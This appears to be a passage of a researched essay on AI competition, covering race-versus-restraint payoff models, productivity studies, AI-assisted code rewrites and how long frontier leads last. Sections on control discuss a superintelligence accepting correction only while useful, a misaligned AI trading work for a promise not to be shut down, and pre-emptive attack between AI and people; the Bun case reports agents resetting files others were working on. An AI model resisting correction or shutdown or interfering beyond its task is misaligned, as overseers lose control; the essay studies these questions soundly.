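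### How much control haste costs

An invented example brings these considerations together. A state values winning the race and keeping control of its AI at 100. It values a rival's victory at 20 if the rival keeps control. Loss of control is worth −100, whoever built the system. If the state holds back, it has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control. The value of restraint is:

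0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) − 0.1 × 100 = 44

Racing raises the state's chance of winning to 70%, but everyone works in more haste and the chance of control falls to 80%:

0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) − 0.2 × 100 = 40.8

Restraint is slightly better. But if racing lowers the chance of control only to 85%, the value of racing is 49.6, and the state should race. The two choices are equal when racing leaves about an 82% chance of control. The state would therefore have to know whether racing lowers its chance of control by more or less than eight percentage points, and nobody can measure that today.

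The same numbers show which dilemma the two sides face. Suppose that the rival has the same options, that both have a 50% chance of winning if both race, and that haste by either side lowers the chance of control to the same level. The value to one state is then:

| Chance of control if anyone races | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Hold back | 44 | 15.2 |
| 80% | Race | 40.8 | 28 |
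| 85% | Hold back | 44 | 22.4 |
| 85% | Race | 49.6 | 36 |

If the chance of control is 80%, the states face a trust dilemma, but at 85% they face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman and their opponents could therefore differ only by a few percentage points in their estimates of control and still reach opposite conclusions about whether trust is enough.

Even at 80%, restraint requires more trust here than in Katzke and Futerman's table. A state should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too, compared with about 11% in theirs. This is because mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone in their table, but only slightly more here (44 against 40.8). An agreement on these terms would therefore need very good inspections.

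Whether racing is better than restraint also depends on how much the state fears its rival's victory. If it values that victory at 0 instead of 20, racing is worth 36 and restraint 35, even if racing lowers the chance of control to 80%. Leaders who describe a rival's victory as a catastrophe are therefore making a case for racing, whether or not they mention safety.

### A careful leader and a careless rival

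Some people want the most careful developer to race because somebody else will build the system if it doesn't. In the example, suppose the rival takes few precautions and would keep control of its AI only 60% of the time, whatever the state does. The state would keep control of its AI 90% of the time if it held back and 80% if it raced. Restraint is now worth 26 and racing 33.6. Racing makes the state's AI more dangerous, but it lowers the chance that the rival's even more dangerous AI comes first.

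This is a good argument if the state is more careful than its rival and will remain so near the end of a close race. But each side tends to believe that it is the more careful one, and may see the other's speed as proof of carelessness. The rival might also have taken more precautions under less pressure. If so, the state is responding to a danger that its own racing helped create. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and warn the United States against provoking it.

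A large lead might let a careful developer slow down when its systems became dangerous. To keep the lead, it would have to stop spies from stealing its work, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a secure lead gives rivals a reason to attack. A careful leader is most useful when its rivals trust it not to use its lead against them, but in that case they may all be willing to slow down together.

### Could people keep control?

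All of these calculations include some chance of losing control, and that chance may turn out to be small. Even Aguirre thinks developers might in theory control superintelligence by expanding its abilities slowly and using formally verified systems, in which they prove mathematically that the software has certain properties. To do this, he thinks, companies would have to almost completely reverse how they now work.

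Expert opinion doesn't settle whether AI will escape its owners' control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such AI need not be superintelligent, and its makers might still contain it. Experience with current systems may not settle the question either. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI warned that developers who can now prevent a critical incident have no assurance that they could control more capable systems.

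Engineers might aim for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this the most paradoxical requirement, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued them, but then its makers must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Or it might decide that keeping people's trust was useful, but then it would have less reason to accept correction once it no longer needed that trust. The paper compares such an AI with the Roman dictators, who held emergency powers and were expected to give them up. Even such successful arrangements tended to expand when the conditions that kept them stable weakened, and a dictator was never far more capable than the Romans around him.

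Another reply to Aguirre is that intelligence is not dangerous until it controls something. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that physical experiments take months or years however clever the experimenter is, and that an AI able to manipulate people would still have to get through technical and institutional barriers. A power station might, for example, require two engineers in different places to operate a switch by hand. By this reasoning, people should limit what AI can reach and worry less about how intelligent it is.

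Such barriers would give people more time, but the same paper concedes that events could move quickly in digital systems and that its measures can't stop an AI that gets past them before anyone responds. A state that hopes to dominate its rivals with superintelligence has to connect the system to weapons, factories and networks and let it act at its own speed, so each barrier the state keeps for safety also reduces the advantage it was racing for.

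### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

An AI with the wrong goals might still find it easier to make deals with people than to fight them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that when agents all have some power, they often settle into arrangements other than conquest. A misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. It might, for example, run a country's factories in return for electricity and a promise not to switch it off.

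A bargain between people and an AI is stable only if each side has something the other wants and trusts the other to keep its word. People might have a lot to offer an AI that needed them to build and repair its machines, but much less to one that could build its own. Rendall and colleagues also describe how mistrust could lead to a fight that neither side wanted. If people feared that the AI was about to become more powerful than them, and the AI expected them to shut it down, each would have a reason to attack first.

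Even a successful bargain with an AI would leave its owner with less power. A company that once gave its AI orders would have to negotiate with it, as a firm does with a supplier it can't replace. The company might still be richer than it was before it had the AI, and people who feared extinction would be relieved, but it would no longer have the control that made the AI race seem worth winning.

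### Stopping short of superintelligence

The easiest way for a group to avoid this problem may be to settle for less capable AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and that several systems, each superhuman in one field, might bring economic benefits similar to AGI's. Opponents of superintelligence also want to keep some of AI's benefits. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has promoted what he calls "95% AI", meaning helpful tools without the last step to superintelligence.

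Aguirre expects AI to absorb power gradually as it becomes more autonomous and general. A program that reads scans gives a hospital more power over its work, but a system that sets the hospital's goals might take that power away. Nobody knows how much an owner should delegate to AI, and competitors that delegate more put pressure on it to go further.

Whether it is safe to stop at limited AI also depends on what others do. If superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage and could be controlled, a state with excellent but limited AI would be at the mercy of a state that built it. If superintelligence can't be controlled, everyone would be in the same danger, whoever built it. Limited AI is therefore a safe choice for a great power only if its rivals also stop or if superintelligence proves impossible. A hospital or an insurer can choose how much autonomy to give its AI, but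 it has no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

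## Whether individual gains add up to stronger organisations

A hospital or an insurer that adopts ordinary AI still has to turn its staff's faster work into better results for the whole organisation. Studies of this compared different things at different times, so their results can seem contradictory. In one experiment, startups that learned how other firms used AI earned almost twice as much as startups that did not. In a large survey, nine in ten executives had noticed no effect on productivity. The studies measured hours, sales or profits, which are only proxies for power.

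### Time saved on email

Microsoft tested its AI assistant, Copilot, on office workers soon after releasing it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months at some point between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Copilot inside the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings.

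Workers who got Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours on email each week, including those who hardly opened it. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. They attribute the whole effect to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. Regular users may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster. But they spent as long in meetings as before, even though people used Copilot most in meetings.

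A worker can read a summary of an email thread on her own, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on the same experiment when it covered 56 firms, suggests another reason. People may move more of their work into meetings if AI makes meetings more useful, for instance by taking notes.

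Firms could buy at most 300 licences at the time. If a firm with 1,000 office workers used all 300, the average saving per user would add up to 390 hours a week, or about 1% of the firm's working time. That would hardly show in its sales even if everyone used the time well. It is also unclear how people used the time they saved. Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but they didn't write noticeably more documents. They may have done better work, but the researchers couldn't tell because Microsoft's data covered only how long people spent in each program, not what they wrote.

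The firm people worked for was the best predictor of how much they used Copilot. At one firm, workers with a licence used it in 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%, although all the firms had volunteered to be early adopters. A worker's industry explained less than a fifth as much of the variation as their firm did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training and management were the cause, but they had no data on either.

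### Startups with the same tools

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether knowing where to use AI matters. They gave 515 fast-growing startups around the world the same technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to pay for them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI. The others attended workshops on general business practice instead, so both groups spent time learning.

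The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff than the other group. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that automated a chain of work from sorting documents to pricing bids. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

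Most startups did not do nearly as well. Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and a few successes can raise an average sharply. Suppose ten startups each earn $1,000, and AI lifts one of them to $10,000 but doesn't change the revenue of the other nine. Average revenue rises to $1,900, or 1.9 times what it was. The real results were less extreme, but a typical startup should not expect to double its revenue.

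Because both groups had AI, the experiment can't show how much a firm gains from using it. It does show that two firms with identical tools can get very different results, which supports the view that the gain depends on how a group organises itself. It also shows that a firm can learn how to organise around AI quickly and cheaply, at least if it has no old structure to change. An insurer with 5,000 employees might study the same cases and take two years to agree on what to change.

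### European firms and their American counterparts

Experiments rarely last long enough to follow established companies through a reorganisation, so economists also look for effects in ordinary business data. Those effects are hard to isolate because companies that use AI were often doing well already. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's customer records and found that American public companies that bought its workplace product were larger, were more valuable and spent more on research than those that didn't.

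In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank tried to separate the effect of AI from such advantages. They used a survey of more than 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI had about 16% higher sales per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country and sector. The gap shrank to 2.8% once the economists also allowed for investment, profitability, debt and total assets.

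Even the smaller gap could mislead, since a good manager might both adopt AI and run a productive company for other reasons. The economists therefore used an instrument, a substitute for a firm's own decision to adopt that its managers can't influence. They built it from American firms:

1. For each European firm, they found the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, innovation, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, and whether it formally monitored its own performance.
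2. They counted the European firm as an adopter if most of those five used AI, whatever the European firm did itself.
3. They compared the sales per employee of the firms they had counted as adopters with those of the rest, allowing for the same things as before.

If a talented manager brings AI into a Portuguese furniture factory, but only one of the factory's five American counterparts uses AI, the method counts the factory as a non-adopter. Her talent therefore can't inflate the apparent effect of AI.

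By this method, AI raised labour productivity by 4.1%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.4% to 8%. Firms did not employ fewer people as a result, and they paid about 3% more per employee.

The method doesn't remove every hidden advantage that AI adopters have. Firms that innovate and monitor themselves closely adopt AI more often, and their American counterparts tend to share these habits. Both habits can raise productivity without AI, and the main comparison doesn't control for either, so part of the 4% may come from good management.

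Larger firms gained more from AI. The estimated gain was 7.9% for firms with at least 250 employees and 4% for those with 50 to 249, while smaller firms showed no clear gain. Firms also gained more if they invested in training or in software and data at the same time. The gain from AI rose by about 5.9 percentage points for each extra 1% of assets a firm spent on training, and by 2.4 points for each extra 1% spent on software and data. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills and the J-curve economists' emphasis on investments that accountants overlook.

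The survey's definition of AI was broad enough to include analysing large amounts of data and automating routine office tasks. Many firms in the sample were doing these things years before they could use a chatbot, so the 4% is an estimate for that older mix of technologies.

### What executives notice

Executives report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of the executives said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

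Some of those firms saw no effect because they had no AI. But even if the 31% that didn't use it all answered "no effect", so did about five in six of the firms that did use it (58 of every 69).

An executive could easily miss an effect of the size the BIS study found. A 4% rise over three years is a little more than 1% a year, and a price rise or a lost customer can change sales per employee by more than that. Executives who reported "no effect" may often have been unable to detect one. They also had little first-hand experience of the technology, since they used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

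They expect more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected rise in output per worker would come from having fewer workers. But employees in the American part of the survey expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

People who believe in the J-curve may think these answers describe the low point before productivity rises. But executives who have spent money on AI have a reason to expect it to pay off eventually, so their forecasts are weak evidence that it will.

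### Looking for the J-curve in company accounts

The accounts of large American companies provide better evidence on whether results dip and then rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers what 510 of them wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Companies boast about AI elsewhere, but American law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports. An AI model sorted each report into one of five stages, from no sign of adoption to AI embedded across the business. By 2025, 11% of the companies had reached the last stage.

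The researchers then checked how each company's net profit margin (the share of revenue it keeps as profit) changed as the company moved between stages. The table gives the difference in margin, in percentage points, from a company that had not adopted AI.

| Stage | All companies | Outside the technology sector |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Pilot projects | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Used in production | +2.8 | +2.4 |
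| Deeply integrated | +5.7 | +12.6 |

For a company outside the technology sector with $1 billion in revenue and a 10% margin, these figures would mean that profit falls from $100 million to $73 million during pilot projects and rises to $226 million after deep integration. Those two results and the 5.7-point result for all companies are statistically significant, but the others could be due to chance.

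The pattern looks like a J, but only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the last stage, while hundreds had run pilots. The dip and the climb therefore come largely from different companies, and nobody knows whether those now running pilots will follow the same path. When Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip is no longer statistically significant, but the higher margins at the last stage remain.

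A few companies can easily distort such results. In a separate calculation, deep adopters outside technology had stock-market values, relative to their assets, about 23% lower than expected. Leaving out two companies, a maker of dental aligners and a payroll firm whose sales had weakened for other reasons, reduced the shortfall to 13%.

Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the higher profits. A profitable company can afford to integrate AI thoroughly, and a company may do so because it already expects a good year.

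They also found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee at any stage. This is hard to reconcile with the J-curve, which is a theory about productivity. It also conflicts with the BIS study, which used almost the same measure and found the largest gains in large firms. Perhaps 510 companies are too few to detect an effect of several per cent, or perhaps the BIS estimate of AI's effect includes the benefits of good management. We can't tell which from these two studies.

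The evidence for the J-curve is therefore mixed. Firms that also invest in training and data gain more, as the theory predicts. The dip has appeared in profits but not in productivity, and only outside the technology sector. The startups in the experiment gained within ten weeks and showed no overall dip, but this may be because they had little to reorganise.

Early gains could also fade. In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Anderson, a professor of management, describes watching a consultant who called himself a poor programmer produce 7,000 lines of code in five minutes with AI. Anderson and his colleagues interviewed people from junior developers to heads of technology, then simulated the later effects. In long projects, shortcuts in AI-written code made later changes harder and used up much of the time that AI had saved at first. Inexperienced staff gained most at the start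 and were worst at noticing these problems.

Anderson also expects teams to lose track of who knows what, because AI lets people specialise quickly and takes over tasks that used to make them talk to one another. These results come from interviews and models, and AI now writes better code than it did when he began. Still, they show that a company that measures AI's benefit in the first month may overestimate the benefit it will have after a year.

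### Two very large rewrites

In software, a few people have recently used AI to do work that would once have taken a team. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI agents to convert its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The conversion took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year without AI.

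Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the conversion with Anthropic's model Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent converted each file, and two others searched the result for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

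About two minutes into the full run, the agents began shelving and resetting files that others were working on. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the project. From then on he mostly watched for problems, and when he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The agents used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Three engineers would cost more than that for a year if each cost over $55,000, leaving aside Sumner's own time. But he says he would never have spent a year on the conversion, because his team would have had to stop fixing and improving Bun. Realistically, he would have kept fixing crashes one by one. The team therefore gained a more stable program, with 128 old bugs gone, rather than a saving in wages.

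The conversion was unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had automated tests, with more than a million checks, that did most of the work that would otherwise have taken people months. A bank that redesigns its loan approvals has no such tests, and its staff may disagree about what the right result is.

The new version introduced 19 known faults that the tests did not catch, and the team has fixed them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of its models before the public could. The estimate of a year for three engineers is his own. However, Willison (2026), a software blogger, inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found good evidence that it ran on the new version. That version reached Claude Code's users about five weeks after Sumner accepted the converted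 code, which was longer than the conversion itself took.

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts code for other developers, converted the software behind its Copilot coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The company's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. One engineer drove most of the work with a team supporting him, and he thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, which understates how many people took part.

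GitHub's rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's, for a similar amount of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub made the change in stages, through 128 sets of changes, with human review and while still releasing new versions. The two projects differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the extra time went on review. But the comparison fits the earlier example of the bank, where drafting was fast and the slower steps determined how long the work took.

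Engineers have long warned against rewrites. Engineer's Codex cites an essay from 2000 that called rewriting code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, and adds that rewrites make engineers feel productive but usually bring the business little. AI has made rewrites much less work, and Shopify, X and Discord have also begun or finished large ones. That work can still be wasted if customers get nothing from it.

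### Ordinary work at a research group

Most office work has neither an exact specification nor a million automatic checks. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met about 65% of Epoch's requirements on average.

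Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

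An AI-written report that meets 82% of the requirements saves less than 82% of the work, because somebody has to find the missing 18%. If she can't tell where it is, she has to check everything. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes four. The group saves six hours on each report, as long as it has enough people who can do the checking.

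The models judge their own work poorly, which makes this harder. Sumner could let agents review one another because the tests eventually exposed their mistakes. In a research group, an agent might reject a colleague's report because it rates its own weaker one higher.

Epoch AI is a small organisation with demanding standards, and its results may not apply to a company that needs a thousand adequate product descriptions. Its test explains how models can get excellent benchmark scores while most executives notice no effect on productivity. But the newest models are closing the gap quickly. Anthropic's best model scored 17 points higher in November than its predecessor did in October.

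### Why the studies seem to disagree

The main studies differ in what they compared and in how they measured success.

| Study | Period | Who was compared | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | 2023–24 | Workers with and without Copilot | Hours spent |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 paper | Startups with and without examples of how to use AI | Revenue and customers |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2019–24 | Firms whose American counterparts did or did not use AI | Sales per employee |
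| Yotzov and colleagues | About 2023 to January 2026 | Each firm with and without AI, in an executive's opinion | Sales per employee |
| Yu and colleagues | 2016–25 | Each company at different stages of adoption | Net profit margin |

Several of the results can be true together if a small share of adopters makes most of the gains. Executives at most firms would then see no gain, even though the average rose. If 11 firms in 100 became 13% more productive and the other 89 stayed the same, the average gain would be about 1.4%. The startup experiment and the S&P 500 study both found the largest gains in a minority of firms.

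Those firms also did more than buy AI. The startups looked for uses across the whole business, the most successful companies in the S&P 500 study had built AI into most of what they did, and Sumner designed a new way of working for his agents before they started. The Copilot trial, by contrast, gave people a tool without changing their jobs, and they saved time on the parts of their work that they controlled. No study followed one established company from handing out tools to reorganising completely, so unusually good companies may be the ones that reorganise well, and they might have prospered anyway.

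### From better results to more power

Of these measures, profit is the closest to power, because a company can spend it on almost anything. Sales per employee is a weaker measure because it can rise without leaving the company better off, for example when the extra money goes to a supplier or to staff. Hours saved on email are an even weaker measure of power.

The startups' lower demand for outside money may be as much a sign of strength as their higher revenue, because a founder who doesn't need an investor can refuse the investor's terms. The Bun rewrite gave its team another kind of power that company accounts would not record, because the team could now do something it had previously ruled out.

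Comparisons between firms also don't show whether adopters gained at their rivals' expense. In the BIS study, a 4% gap could mean that adopters sold 4% more per employee and rivals lost nothing. It could also mean that adopters sold 2% more and rivals 2% less, because customers switched to the adopters. Only the first would make the economy richer, but a firm concerned with its power relative to its rivals might not care which happened, because the gap is the same.

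None of these studies covers an army, a ministry or a political party, and evidence from companies applies to such groups only in part. They too have slow steps and staff who resist reorganisation, but they have no sales figures to show early that a change has failed. A tax office could count the extra tax it collects, but an army may not learn whether AI has made it stronger until it fights.

### How far older results apply to newer AI

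The Copilot trial tested an assistant that summarised emails and drafted text, and the BIS survey ended in 2024. Neither covers agents that can finish a day's work alone. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for OpenAI's large business customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025. An executive looking back over three years in January 2026 was mostly recalling a time when her staff used AI lightly. The old averages probably understate what a firm can gain today, although more use does not necessarily mean more benefit.

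The differences between firms are more likely to last. In 2023 and 2024, a worker's firm mattered more than her job there, and in the startup experiment, firms with the same leading models still differed greatly. A company with better AI still has to work out which tasks to rebuild first, although an agent could help. Better AI may even widen the differences, because a firm that knows how to use an agent for a whole project gains more from each improvement than a firm that uses it for email.

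The finding on meetings is the most likely to go out of date. Many meetings exist to divide work among colleagues and keep them informed, and an engineer who directs 64 agents has far fewer colleagues to inform.

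## Whether an advantage over rivals lasts

A group that gets better results from AI may still gain nothing on its rivals, who can usually buy or copy similar AI within months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the steps from better AI to actual success, any of which can fail. A group first has to develop the AI and put it to use. The AI then has to give it a specific competitive advantage. Finally, the group needs a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into profit, diplomatic success or military victory while an opponent tries to prevent it.

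### What counts as an advantage

AI has too many uses for anyone to assess them all, so Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Better AI may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, depending on the use.

Adopting AI can give a decisive advantage over rivals, a limited one, almost none, or a disadvantage. A chess program gives its user a decisive advantage over any unaided human player. An AI coach that takes a second off a runner's time gives her a substantial advantage over runners of her own standard, but she will still lose to one who is ten seconds faster. If a stock exchange collects orders and carries them out once a second, a trader whose AI reacts a hundredth of a second sooner gains almost nothing. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and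 the first to swerve loses, a car whose AI always avoids a crash puts its driver at a disadvantage, because an opponent who knows this can keep going.

The advantage a technology gives also changes once both sides have it. Chess players now prepare with programs that none of them can beat. In *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020), Lohn wrote that technology had reduced the disadvantage of the side with the weaker starting position.

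Lohn expects AI to bring only a few decisive advantages, because opponents will find countermeasures and other bottlenecks will hold the leader back. He also thinks one side's lead in AI may be small and brief.

### How long the best models stay ahead

The lead of the best models is easiest to measure against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

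These figures depend on the day the lag is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and it fell another day behind with each day after that. The lag at release has shown no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are mostly longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index that Epoch AI builds from several security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored 160 in October, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). By then the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on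 Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap for two slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Followers can catch up faster in cybersecurity than in overall ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. Its assessment (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

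The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A company's own work is more like a private test, so open-weight models may be further behind on that work than on public benchmarks. Raschka points out that the companies with the best models may also have been using them privately for some time before release.

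These figures all describe a lead in building AI. Two companies that rent the same model have no lead over each other. If one rents the best model and the other downloads a free one, the first is ahead by a few months, which is little time to reorganise. GitHub's conversion of its Copilot software took about 14.5 weeks. If a company began such a project because it had the best model, its rivals could be downloading an equally good one before it finished.

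Even during those months, the better model helps only with work that the other can't do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) judged that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models were ahead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. It estimated that open models reached the same task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But they may not catch up if they are improving quickly mainly because their developers have closed models to copy.

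### How much of the catching up is copying

Rivals can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of getting around restrictions to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that the practice has since broadened and could undercut American limits on chip sales to China. Its review drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

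These documents show that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how much they gain by it. If they depend on copying, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models, but if they owe more to their own research, restrictions would mostly lose those companies customers. It may also be too late for restrictions to work. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that the best open-weight models are now good enough to distil from, so a laboratory doesn't need Claude or GPT. He thinks this weakens the claim that open models are merely copies, but it does so only partly, since those open-weight models may themselves have been distilled from American ones.

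Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with less computing power might keep up with richer ones by finding better methods faster, reproducing the leaders' innovations or training on the leaders' outputs. Only the first would give them a chance of overtaking the leaders, although catching up by copying makes it easier to overtake them later. Any technique that helps rich laboratories equally leaves the gap unchanged.

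A leader whose rivals can only copy it may therefore stay ahead indefinitely, but never by much. Copying affects armies too. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into American military systems if they can copy the public models those systems rely on. This looks like the case Horowitz considered in which companies spread military AI and early adopters soon lose their advantage.

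AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* concludes that China follows too closely for the United States to gain a sustained, decisive advantage. That is reasonable while progress continues roughly as it has. It would no longer hold if AI sped up research so much that a three-month lead became equal to years of progress at today's pace, and if the leader kept its newest models private so nobody could distil them.

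### Plans for using a short lead

Lohn divides theories of victory into six categories. One is dominance, in which a competitor is strong enough to impose its will on a weaker one. He calls this the main American approach to AI, among companies and between states. A lead of a few months is a poor basis for dominance unless the leader can use those months to do something its rivals can't undo.

States can also try denial, which means preventing adversaries from reaching their goals. The United States has tried this by restricting exports and protecting intellectual property. Denial can increase a state's relative power without improving its own AI, but it works only as long as rivals don't find a way around it, and distillation may be one way.

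A third theory is cooperation, in which partners share the supply chain and the rewards. It depends least on staying ahead, because a country that supplies a necessary part of everyone's AI can keep profiting after its own models fall behind, though its rivals will profit too.

### Level with rivals, but worse off

When a group's rivals catch up, they can all end up worse off than before any of them adopted AI. Suppose two political parties compete for $100 million in donations and each gets half. AI agents that write personal appeals to donors would cost a party $10 million. If only one party uses them, it would get 70% of the donations, but if both do, they would split the donations evenly again. The table shows what each party has left after paying for any agents it uses, in millions of dollars. The first number in each cell is for the party choosing the row.

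| | Rival does without | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Do without** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **Adopt** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

A party that adopts the agents gets $60 million instead of $50 million if its rival does without them, and $40 million instead of $30 million if its rival adopts them too. Adopting them leaves it $10 million better off either way, so both parties do. They are then as evenly matched as before, but each has $10 million less, having paid that amount to the supplier of the agents.

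This happens because the parties are fighting over a fixed sum. If the agents also found new donors and raised total donations to more than $120 million, both parties would end up with more money than they started with. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to cure more patients benefits even if other hospitals do the same. Advertisers, litigants and armies often compete over something fixed, so their gains can cancel out even when their AI is excellent.

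The parties face a prisoner's dilemma, so promising not to use the agents won't help them, but a legal limit on campaign spending might. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That would be true if the two states face a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman believe, rather than a prisoner's dilemma like the parties'.

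### A new target

Rivals that adopt the same technology may also make each other less safe. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argued that as an army becomes more capable through digital technology, it also comes to depend on that technology, which gives its enemy a valuable target.

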